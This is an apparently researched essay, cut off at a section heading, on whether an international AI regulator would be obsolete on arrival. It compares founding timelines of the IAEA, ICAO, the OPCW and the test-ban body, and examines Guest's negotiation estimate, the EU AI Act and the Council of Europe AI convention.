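# Institutional lag in AI governance: could an international regulator be obsolete before it is built?

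## The objection and what it assumes

An international regulator for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a standing body, created by several states, that sets or supervises rules for AI. It might only publish standards, or it might also inspect the sites where companies train their models. A common objection is that such a body would arrive too late. Governments need years to negotiate, ratify and staff an international organisation, while AI changes within months, so by the time the organisation opens, the technology may have changed or already spread too widely. Institutional lag is the usual name for this delay between a change in technology and the point at which institutions able to deal with it are working.

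### The 2023 proposal and the reply

The present debate dates largely from the spring of 2023. On 22 May, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wrote that the most powerful projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The new authority would cover any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how they deployed a model. Projects below that level would be exempt, and individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may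 say.

The founders did not expect the agency to appear at once. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what it might one day require, and national governments could follow. They also conceded that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and that the number of actors trying to build it was rising fast, which critics would use against the idea.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the proposal within weeks. On 12 June he told reporters that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA and would first set up an advisory body to prepare the options, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). The next day, Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) replied that founding such an institution fast enough to match AI's progress was "likely a pipe dream", given the history of nuclear arms control.

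Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, worked out the reply most fully. They compared four bodies proposed as models: the IAEA, the physics laboratory CERN, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They found that speed was a problem with all four. An IAEA research project takes one to two years at best to produce results. ICAO takes two years on average to adopt a new standard. The IPCC needed decades to gain credibility. They expected that frontier AI might run on consumer hardware by the time states had built a CERN-style laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Recent attempts at treaties on subjects such as migration and the oceans had failed or dragged on for years, while the leading AI models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely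 available.

The objection has since become common. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in its first report that governance systems cannot keep up, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace*. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. But few people do more than assert the objection. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists the speed of AI among the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", but cites only Hausenloy and Dennis for the claim that AI outruns institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends an AI agency against three main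 criticisms (states disagree about the risk, software is intangible, the IAEA itself failed), none of which concerns speed.

### Older forms of the worry

The idea that society lags behind its technology is at least a century old. The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in a 1922 book on social change. He divided culture into a material part, such as tools and infrastructure, and a non-material part, such as rules and beliefs. He held that the material part changes faster, which leaves people poorly adjusted to their own inventions for a time. His stock example was the car, which became faster well before anyone built roads to suit it. Critics complained that nobody could measure the gap, and the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1959 that saying an institution lags is a judgement about where it ought to be, presented as an observation about time. His complaint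 applies to AI too, because anyone who says that governance is behind needs to explain what it should be able to do by now.

David Collingridge gave the worry its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma begins with an information problem: a technology's effects are hard to predict until people have developed it extensively and use it widely. By then there is a power problem, because the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (Just Security), points out that most states have worked on the information problem by setting up institutes to foresee harms. Collingridge himself saw more promise in easing the power problem by keeping decisions flexible or reversible. Chesterman doubts that this is easy either, since a regulator that waits may act too late. The International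 AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. States that found an international regulator early must design it before they understand the technology's effects, but if they wait, they may no longer have the means to make it effective.

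The pacing problem is the more general claim that technology tends to change faster than the law and the bodies that govern it. In 2009, the business writer Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, trace the idea to Collingridge and to work by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. To show that a particular institution will arrive too late, one also needs to know how long it takes to build and how long its subject takes to change.

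### How an international body comes into being, and what it might do

The usual route to an international regulator has seven stages. Somebody makes a proposal. States then negotiate over who may join, what powers the body will have, who pays and who votes. Governments sign the final text, which signals their intention but ordinarily does not bind them until they ratify it. To ratify the treaty, each state approves it through its own constitutional procedure, often a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified. The body then has to hire staff, who must write the first working rules, such as a testing standard or a manual for inspectors.

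A single figure for "how long it takes" often covers only one or two of these stages. The IAEA, for instance, opened in July 1957, nine months after 81 nations approved its statute, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2023). Those nine months exclude the earlier negotiation and the later work of making inspections function. For AI, the late stages could be as slow as the diplomacy. Hausenloy and Dennis counted only a few dozen leading experts then testing models for dangerous abilities, and expected an inspectorate to need long and costly training.

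Some of the stages are optional. The IPCC was created through resolutions of two existing UN organisations, so no country had to ratify a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress will start from non-binding agreements. But the process can still take years without a treaty. Guterres convened his advisory body in 2023, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the next chance to review the mandate of either comes in 2027 or 2028.

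How much of this route a body must travel depends on its job. The lightest job is to gather evidence and tell governments what AI can do. A regulator could also set common standards for testing models or reporting incidents, which states would then apply at home. It could check compliance too, though proposals differ on whom to check. An agency modelled on ICAO would certify whole jurisdictions, while one modelled on the IAEA would check individual companies and computing clusters. The heaviest job is to license or forbid models, and OpenAI's founders took a position near that end in the 2023 statement. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose a lighter agency that would keep a shared evidence base, support common standards and help governments build up their own regulators, without licensing every model.

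Lighter tasks, such as gathering evidence, are quicker to set up and stay useful for longer. A panel that gathers evidence can study a surprising new model, but a licensing authority has no power over that model if its legal definitions do not cover it.

### Four meanings of "obsolete"

People who predict that an AI regulator would be obsolete have at least four different failures in mind.

A regulator could be obsolete before it is built if the political bargain behind it no longer makes sense. States join a regulator because each gets something in return for what it gives up. At the IAEA, as Chesterman describes it, states got access to the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in return for promising not to make weapons. A similar bargain over AI would lose its point if the benefits on offer became freely available, or if the states meant to hold back had already gone ahead. Talks on military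 AI may be heading this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes negotiators working towards binding limits, chiefly on autonomous weapons, while armed forces are already experimenting with AI and mostly want help using it safely.

A regulator can also keep its members and its purpose but measure the wrong thing. Any rule needs an observable quantity to act on. OpenAI's founders suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which works as long as they remain a fair guide to what a model can do. If developers learn to get the same abilities from much less computing, an inspector can follow the rule faithfully and still miss models it was meant to catch.

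A regulator could also be obsolete because the relevant actors are out of its reach. An agency designed to oversee a handful of companies has little control over thousands of people who have downloaded a capable model. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that AI is difficult, if not impossible, to contain, especially as open-source models multiply. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, and software does not. But part of their argument doesn't depend on delay. If software is impossible to contain, it was already impossible to contain when the regulator was proposed, and a regulator founded overnight would fail too. The argument from lag needs the narrower claim that oversight is feasible now but won't be by the time the regulator opens.

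The last failure, that the body cannot change its rules, determines whether the other three are permanent. A regulator that measures the wrong thing in its first year can measure something better in its second if its founders gave it the power to do so. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model and, because AI develops quickly, recommend a body like the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise its radio regulations at regular conferences.

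A regulator may also fail because it is weak rather than obsolete. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of Iran, where the IAEA's verification identified breaches of the rules, but its Board's resolution finding Iran in breach came only in June 2025, years after the violations. The IAEA lacked the means to make a sovereign state comply, but nothing in that record suggests it was looking for the wrong materials or in the wrong country. As a rough test, a regulator is weak if more money and firmer backing from member states would fix the problem, whereas an obsolete one could have both and still fail.

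A plan that never becomes an institution is not obsolete either. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the UN after the Second World War, would have given an international organisation control of fissionable materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Faster diplomacy would presumably not have saved the plan. Many sceptics of an AI agency are really making a similar argument, that the United States and China will not agree. They may be right, but that argument is about national interests and would hold even if AI stopped improving.

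### The argument, premise by premise

With those cases set aside, the objection runs as follows:

1. Building an international regulator takes years, from serious proposal to first working rules.
2. In those years, what the regulator is meant to govern changes materially.
3. The regulator cannot adjust enough to make up for the change, either while states are building it or once it is open.
4. So the regulator will be obsolete on opening.

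The conclusion follows if "changes materially" means a change in something the regulator's design relies on. But the evidence people offer for the second premise is nearly always about capability. The UN panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle has been doubling every few months. If the doubling time is six months, a regulator that takes three years to build will open when models can handle tasks 64 times as complex as when work on it began. If the doubling time is four months, the factor is about 500. Either increase would make a rule that listed dangerous tasks by name obsolete, but a rule requiring every company with a very large computing cluster to admit inspectors could still work, provided that dangerous models still came out of such clusters. The risk of obsolescence therefore depends on how fast the things a rule relies on change (who builds the models, with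 what equipment, and whether outsiders can tell). These may change more slowly than capability, or in some cases faster.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Hausenloy and Dennis treat a two-year wait for an aviation standard as typical of international bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues instead that an agency could start with modest safeguards and responsibilities and add to them gradually. Tee Wee Ang, an ethics specialist at the UN's cultural organisation UNESCO, said in September 2026 that it was too early to conclude that policymakers had lost control, according to Arab News' *Frankly Speaking*. He cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a framework that governments can adapt as the technology develops. But the recommendation is easy to keep current because it is not binding, so it offers only limited reassurance to advocates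 of inspections.

Which years in the first premise matter also depends on which failure one fears. If the fear is that AI will spread beyond reach, the whole period from today until the first inspection counts, because nothing negotiators write will stop the spread in the meantime. If the fear is that the regulator will measure the wrong thing, only the time between the final text and the first working rules counts, because negotiators can redraft a definition until the text is final. For the IAEA, the gap between an approved statute and an open agency was those nine months, however long the earlier diplomacy took. If the fear is that the regulator will be unable to change its rules, the harm comes mainly after it opens, so faster negotiation would do little to prevent it. A figure such as "seven years to build" is therefore of little use unless it is clear which period it covers.

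The prediction that a regulator will be obsolete is a reason not to build one only if no faster or better option exists. The numbered argument concerns a regulator built along the usual route, and if it succeeds, it counts against that route. Chesterman and Hall accept that AI advances faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire, but conclude that a coalition of willing states should begin at once rather than wait for a universal treaty. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, recalls that governments created the International Energy Agency swiftly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and urges them to treat AI in the same way. Even a regulator that opened with outdated rules might be worth having if it had trained inspectors and a right of entry, since amending a rule is normally easier than founding an organisation. An opponent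 would have to show that the rules could not be amended in time, or that the regulator would do harm in the meantime, for instance by persuading governments that the problem was being dealt with.

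## How long international bodies take to build

The first premise, that building an international regulator takes years, is the easiest of the three to check. States have founded technical bodies together since the International Telegraph Union of 1865, and most of the dates are on record. The time needed varies a great deal from one body to another.

### An estimate for an AI agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to negotiate a demanding agreement on AI safety. The agreement would bar companies and governments from training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with goals its makers did not intend. Inspectors would check data centres, and members would keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. Guest thought a formal treaty would best suit such heavy obligations, but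 he did not insist on one.

He started by picking five groups of past agreements. He took the mean negotiating time in each and weighted the groups by how relevant he thought each was to AI.

| Group of agreements | What Guest timed | Mean (years) | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
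| First agreements to cover a key category of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
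| All five | | | 100% | 4.54 |

The weighted mean is about 4.5 years, and it depends heavily on the safeguards agreements. Under these agreements, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires. They have a fifth of the weight but contribute 1.88 of the 4.54 years. The other four groups contribute 2.66 years with 80% of the weight, so the mean without the safeguards agreements is about 3.3 years (2.66 / 0.8).

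The slow group could be left out because each agreement was between one country and an existing agency, and a country with no weapons programme had little reason to hurry. But it is the only group that deals purely with inspection, and the only one Guest timed up to entry into force. He timed the other four only to signature. The slow group may therefore be a better guide to when inspectors could start work.

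The groups also overlap, because the security agreements that a great power proposed are a subset of the multilateral agreements since 1945. Guest took the figures for both from the political scientist Nicole Simonelli, so half of the weight comes from one dataset. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011), Simonelli studied the negotiation of 168 agreements. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. If that holds for AI, a UN proposal might speed up an agreement on testing standards and slow down one on dangerous military uses.

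An agreement's terms also seem to affect how long it takes to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) studied a random sample of agreements and found that bargaining lasted twice as long when the agreement had no end date. A regulator with a fixed term might therefore be quicker to negotiate, although the difference may arise because states prefer fixed terms for easier subjects.

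Guest lowered the 4.5-year figure to a best guess of four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he thought frightened governments would hurry. He did not go much lower because they might also stall to keep their options open while they learned which safety measures worked.

Guest counted the four years from what he calls a risk awareness moment, when officials and the public worry enough about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become politically possible. If that moment came at the end of 2026, his central estimate for signing would be the end of 2030, with an interval from 2028 to 2034. The estimate applies only if Washington and Beijing negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even after such a moment and with advocates pushing hard. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what they wanted by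 a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

He thought it 70% likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or states would mostly be following it informally. He reasoned that governments alarmed enough to sign would want the protection at once, and that some might begin to comply during the talks to show good faith. He acknowledged that states might not trust each other without rigorous checks, and that complex checks would be slow to put in place. But he had not looked at how long earlier inspection systems took to set up, so his six-month estimate rests on a guess about governments' motivation.

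A newly signed treaty has no inspectors, and some treaties never take effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of START II, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed as a follow-up to START I. It would still count as a success in a table of negotiating times.

### Where the time went in four cases

The delay in founding an international body can vary widely, as four cases show: the IAEA, ICAO, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the organisation meant to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

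| Body | Start of talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspection or standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 2 years 10 months (1953–56) | 9 months (1956–57) | About 5 years (inspection, 1962) |
| ICAO | 5 weeks (1944) | 2 years 4 months (1944–47) | 1 year (standard, 1948) |
| OPCW | About 13 years (1980–93) | 4 years 3 months (1993–97) | A few months (inspection, 1997) |
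| Test ban organisation | 2 years 8 months (1994–96) | 30 years so far | Not reached |

#### The IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States then spent most of the next year in a dispute with the Soviet Union, which wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. According to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, the Soviet government took until late September 1954 to answer a memorandum that the Americans had handed over on 1 May.

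By then the United States had decided to go ahead regardless. According to David Fischer, who served on the agency's preparatory staff and later wrote its history, Washington and seven friendly governments drafted a statute and planned to open the agency before inviting anyone else. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. Twelve governments then settled nearly the whole text in eight weeks in the spring of 1956, and a conference of more than 80 states approved it that October.

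They could move this fast partly because membership required so little. A state that joined was legally obliged only to pay its share of the budget, and it did not have to admit inspectors unless it accepted help from the agency. Entry into force also required only eighteen ratifications, including any three of five leading nuclear states.

Most of the delay came after the IAEA opened. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower wanted the agency to reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, distribute that material for use in power stations, check that nobody turned it back into weapons, and act as a clearing house for nuclear knowledge. By 1957 none of this was likely to happen soon. There was a glut of nuclear material, which Eisenhower had presumed scarce, and competitive nuclear power was further off than he had imagined. Scientists had revealed most of the secrets at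 a UN conference in 1955. Euratom, the new European atomic agency, drew up an inspection system while the IAEA was still struggling with its own. The IAEA's board spent week-long sessions in 1958 arguing over matters such as who should represent China, and its French member reportedly thought the whole enterprise premature.

The IAEA placed its first site under safeguards, a Japanese research reactor, in 1959, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a small reactor in Norway, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. The staff could draw up a complete safeguards system only after American and Soviet views on inspection began to converge in 1963, and a second system, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, followed by 1971. People who want an "IAEA for AI" generally mean the agency as it was after 1971, which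 took nearly two decades to build. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, starts counting at the end of the Second World War, and by that count the agency's founding in 1957 alone took over a decade.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the best-known model for an AI regulator, was largely obsolete when it opened, at least by the standard of what its founder wanted it to do. It recovered, partly through luck in how its statute was drafted. At the 1956 conference, Thailand proposed letting the agency also inspect a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. The more cynical delegates let the clause through because they could not imagine a government asking. The clause later gave the agency a legal basis for its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

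#### Civil aviation

ICAO's founders were much quicker to agree. Delegates from 52 nations met in Chicago on 1 November 1944 and had a convention by 7 December. They managed this by leaving out what they could not settle. The United States wanted open competition between airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Neither gave way, and states went on to negotiate landing rights in bilateral deals. Delegates agreed far more easily on technical subjects such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

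Ratification was the slow stage. The convention needed 26 ratifications. Spain provided the last on 5 March 1947, and ICAO came into being thirty days later. It adopted its first standard, on personnel licensing, in April 1948. Advocates of an aviation model for AI can fairly cite the five weeks of negotiation in Chicago, but the delegates there were mostly agreeing on practices that airlines and governments already knew well. AI developers have no comparable settled practice for testing frontier models.

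#### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Negotiation was the slowest part of establishing the Chemical Weapons Convention. A working group in Geneva took up the subject in 1980, but states did not sign the convention until January 1993. Much of the difficulty was over the powers they were giving up. Wasil and colleagues explain that any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state cannot refuse. The convention entered into force in April 1997, six months after the 65th ratification, and the OPCW began inspecting within a few months.

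Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in under three years, between January 1994 and September 1996. It has still not entered into force, because all 44 states on a named list of countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

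Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice over which states must ratify it before it takes effect. They may want to name the United States and China, since limits on frontier models would mean little without them, but then either country could block the treaty indefinitely. Requiring only a set number of ratifications, as the aviation and chemical weapons treaties did, brings a treaty into force sooner but possibly without the states that matter most. The IAEA's formula was a compromise that required any three of five named states, and it brought the agency's statute into force within a year.

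### What interim bodies achieved

In all four cases states set up a temporary organisation to work while the ratifications came in. The aviation body is the clearest success. Delegates at Chicago expected a long wait, so they wrote a separate interim agreement creating a provisional organisation for at most three years. It came into existence on 6 June 1945, according to ICAO, and its council first met that August, eight months after the conference. The council held 66 meetings over its first seven sessions. ICAO records that states gave the provisional organisation the same structure as the permanent body to keep continuity. Its president, Edward Warner, stayed on to lead the permanent council until 1957, according to ICAO's *1945*. The provisional body had no power over economic matters, as the FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes, but it gave airlines and national authorities an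 international organisation to work with about twenty months before the permanent one legally existed.

The IAEA's preparatory commission began work on the day the statute opened for signature. Representatives of 18 states ran it, and Fischer describes a staff that worked until the small hours seven days a week. In a year the commission produced a budget, a first programme, rules of procedure, and draft agreements with Austria and the UN. It could copy most of this from other UN organisations. The programme was the hardest part, because the commission had little guidance beyond the statute's broad wording. It recommended that the agency prepare for safeguards and recruit inspectors, but it did not design an inspection system, and the lack of one delayed the agency until the 1960s.

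The chemical weapons commission had a better starting point because the convention came with a long annex that set out how inspections would work. The commission used the four years before entry into force to write the detailed procedures and train inspectors, so the OPCW could start inspections within months, whereas the IAEA had needed about five years. But this faster start depended on the time states had already spent arguing over the text of the annex.

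The test ban treaty's preparatory commission, set up in 1996 as a temporary body, has become more or less permanent. It has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But it may not send inspectors to a suspicious site, because states agreed to allow on-site inspections only when the treaty is in force, which it still is not. An interim AI body could probably collect incident reports, develop tests and train staff on similar terms, but it could not enter a data centre against the owner's wishes unless a government gave it the legal power.

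These histories allow a rough check on Guest's forecast. If an AI agreement matched the fastest time at each stage among the three bodies with inspection powers, it would take two years and eight months to negotiate (as the test ban did), nine months to ratify (the IAEA) and a few months to start inspecting (the OPCW), a little under four years in total. No actual body matched all three times. Adding the same times for ratification and starting inspections to Guest's four years gives about five years from alarm to first inspection. States can therefore build such a body within a government's term in office, but only if nothing goes wrong, and in most of the cases above at least one stage went badly.

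### Fewer inspectorates, and a quicker route

Inspection bodies have also become rarer. Researchers at an Uppsala University workshop reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how a breach would be discovered. Agreements with an independent body that can check what states report rank highest, followed by those under which states report on themselves, and then those that only let members raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight of any kind.

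States made seventeen new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Washington and Moscow had negotiated it in about a year, but they could draw on inspection practices from START I. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires a political moment when rivals trust each other somewhat and both have a great deal to lose from undetected cheating. They think that moment passed after the end of the Cold War. If so, averages over the whole period since 1945 are too optimistic a guide to the prospects for an AI inspectorate now. The count does not show whether states tried to write verified agreements after 2000 and failed, or mostly stopped trying. At least one attempt failed in 2001, when major powers blocked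 a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that inspectors might expose companies' proprietary information. AI developers could raise the same objection.

Wan and colleagues find more hope in the Oslo Process, the talks that produced a ban on cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode go on killing civilians for years. By 2007 a group of states had tired of the UN's forum on conventional weapons, where any member could block a decision, so they started separate talks. Only states that accepted the goal beforehand took part. They gave themselves two years, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and admitted civil society groups. They adopted a convention in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010. More than 100 states have joined.

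The United States, Russia and China have not joined the convention, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has still made using such weapons more damaging to a country's reputation, and they recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. The precedent is weaker for a regulator of frontier models. A weapons ban can do some good even if the largest owners stay out, because other countries give up their weapons. The companies that train the most capable models are concentrated in the United States and China, so an AI regulator without those two countries would have few frontier developers to regulate. The cluster munitions convention also has no inspectorate, so its negotiators avoided the kind of argument that took up much of the 1980s in the chemical weapons talks. The Oslo method looks more useful for common standards,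 or for an agreement that the great powers might join later, as the Soviet Union did with the IAEA.

### What experts expect, and the talks that failed

European specialists surveyed in spring 2024 were divided on whether treaties or international bodies would have established "robust instruments of global AI governance" by 2030. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this Delphi study, a survey that collects expert judgements anonymously over several rounds. Of the 22 officials, academics, campaigners and business people who took part, six (28%, after rounding) thought the outcome likely or very likely, eight (37%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and eight were neutral. Yet 86% called it desirable, and 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the following ten years.

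The 28% is a share of respondents, not a 28% chance. The panel was also tiny, with only two members from industry, and respondents could interpret "robust" differently. One might count the Council of Europe's AI convention, while another might require an inspectorate. In a second round, the panel rated cooperation through the UN system as the least important of five possible forums, below technical standards bodies and smaller groups of states. The panel mostly favoured regulation, so its doubts about a global body carry some weight.

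They may have had in mind the many negotiations that come to nothing, which studies of duration usually leave out. Simonelli's figures, and therefore half of Guest's weighting, cover only agreements that states reached. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, by the economists Moser and Rose, opens with the Doha round of world trade talks, then still unfinished after more than a decade, but it measures how long trade talks last using 88 regional agreements that governments had concluded. Negotiations with no closing date cannot enter such an average, so it excludes Doha, the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the inspection plan for biological weapons.

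Studies that count only concluded treaties can greatly understate how long negotiations take. Suppose states open ten negotiations, conclude four after an average of three years, and never finish the other six. A study of the treaties would report a mean of three years, although most of the negotiations never produced one. This bias can also make recent talks look quick, since a negotiation that began five years ago appears in the data only if it took less than five years.

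Guest found no usable data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose, so he estimated the chance of serious talks from his own judgement. His four-year figure measures how long successful negotiations take and does not indicate how often negotiations succeed. He left open whether even a successful negotiation would finish before a catastrophe.

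## Agreements overtaken while they are negotiated

Guest's central estimate is that talks would take four years, which is long enough for governments to change their minds about AI. Negotiators might finish an agreement that its sponsors no longer want, or find halfway through that their instructions have changed.

### Why a bargain might go stale

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that almost any agreement states try to reach before very advanced AI exists would be overtaken during negotiations. When he wrote in March 2025, he thought most governments had not yet grasped how much AI would matter. As evidence, he cites their mild response to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced AI chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, yet neither India nor the EU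 fought it as hard as he thinks the stakes warranted.

Leicht expects each government to wake up to AI several times, each time revising its view of which risks are real and which benefits it must not miss. Talks that last for years will span several of these revisions.

A government that changes its view may also move AI into a different policy area. Suppose officials negotiated compromises with consumer protection in mind. Once ministers come to see AI as a question of economic strategy or national security, they judge those compromises by other standards. AI also becomes more important politically, so decisions pass from technical advisers to ministers and heads of government, who reopen the text because they have little reason to trust what people with different priorities wrote.

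Leicht doubts that governments can avoid this problem by planning ahead. If they send security specialists to the talks and AI's first big disruption is in the labour market, they have to start again, but if they wait until everyone understands AI, they may be far too late. He concludes that they should prepare to make narrow deals in a crisis.

His second argument, which does not depend on delay, is that the United States needs little from other countries on AI, and that neither Washington nor Beijing wants outsiders examining its best models.

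### The EU AI Act

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, placing duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and leaving most alone. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products and which have no single use to classify because they can do many different tasks.

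Legislators began addressing this gap before most of the public had heard of it. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reports that the Council, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament both proposed widening the high-risk class to include general-purpose and generative systems. The Council's text dates from 2022, so officials must have drafted most of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year.

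After ChatGPT's release, national leaders took an interest, much as Leicht describes. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models, and negotiators reached a deal only in December. Leicht says the Act almost failed. Parliament approved it in March 2024, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, and it became law that summer, just over three years after the proposal.

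Leicht is right that politicians reopened the earlier compromise, but they kept most of it. The final Act retains the 2021 risk categories and adds separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk" (which the EU identifies partly by training compute). These late additions have few equivalents elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer. It found no binding duty outside the EU on developers to evaluate their models.

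The older part of the Act has been delayed. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first group of duties will therefore begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the proposal, have applied to new models since August 2025.

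Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht now thinks the Act has faltered, partly because of its repeated delays. But the high-risk duties may have been delayed more by unfinished technical work than by changed priorities. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following official European standards. The EU published the reference to the first of these, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Under the original timetable, the duties would have applied for over two months before any such standard was available. An international regulator could have the same trouble with its first working rules.

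### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI, and a closer parallel to a global agreement than the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks partly from interviews. A preparatory committee began work in 2019. The negotiating committee held its first full meeting in April 2022 and finished the text in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature that September.

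Little bargaining took place for much of the first year. The European Commission slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because the AI Act was unfinished and the Commission wanted the two texts to agree. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. The Americans also had difficulty because Congress had passed no general AI law to guide their position. Governments may be slow to reach international agreements on AI while they are still debating their domestic rules.

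The arrival of ChatGPT did not upset these talks as it had the EU's. The drafters had chosen to regulate uses of AI and their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without naming particular kinds of system. The Council of Europe argues that AI law has to protect people "whatever the technology". Hoxtell points to the organisation's cybercrime convention, which is still in use after more than two decades because its drafters wrote it the same way.

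#### A concession that may have bought nothing

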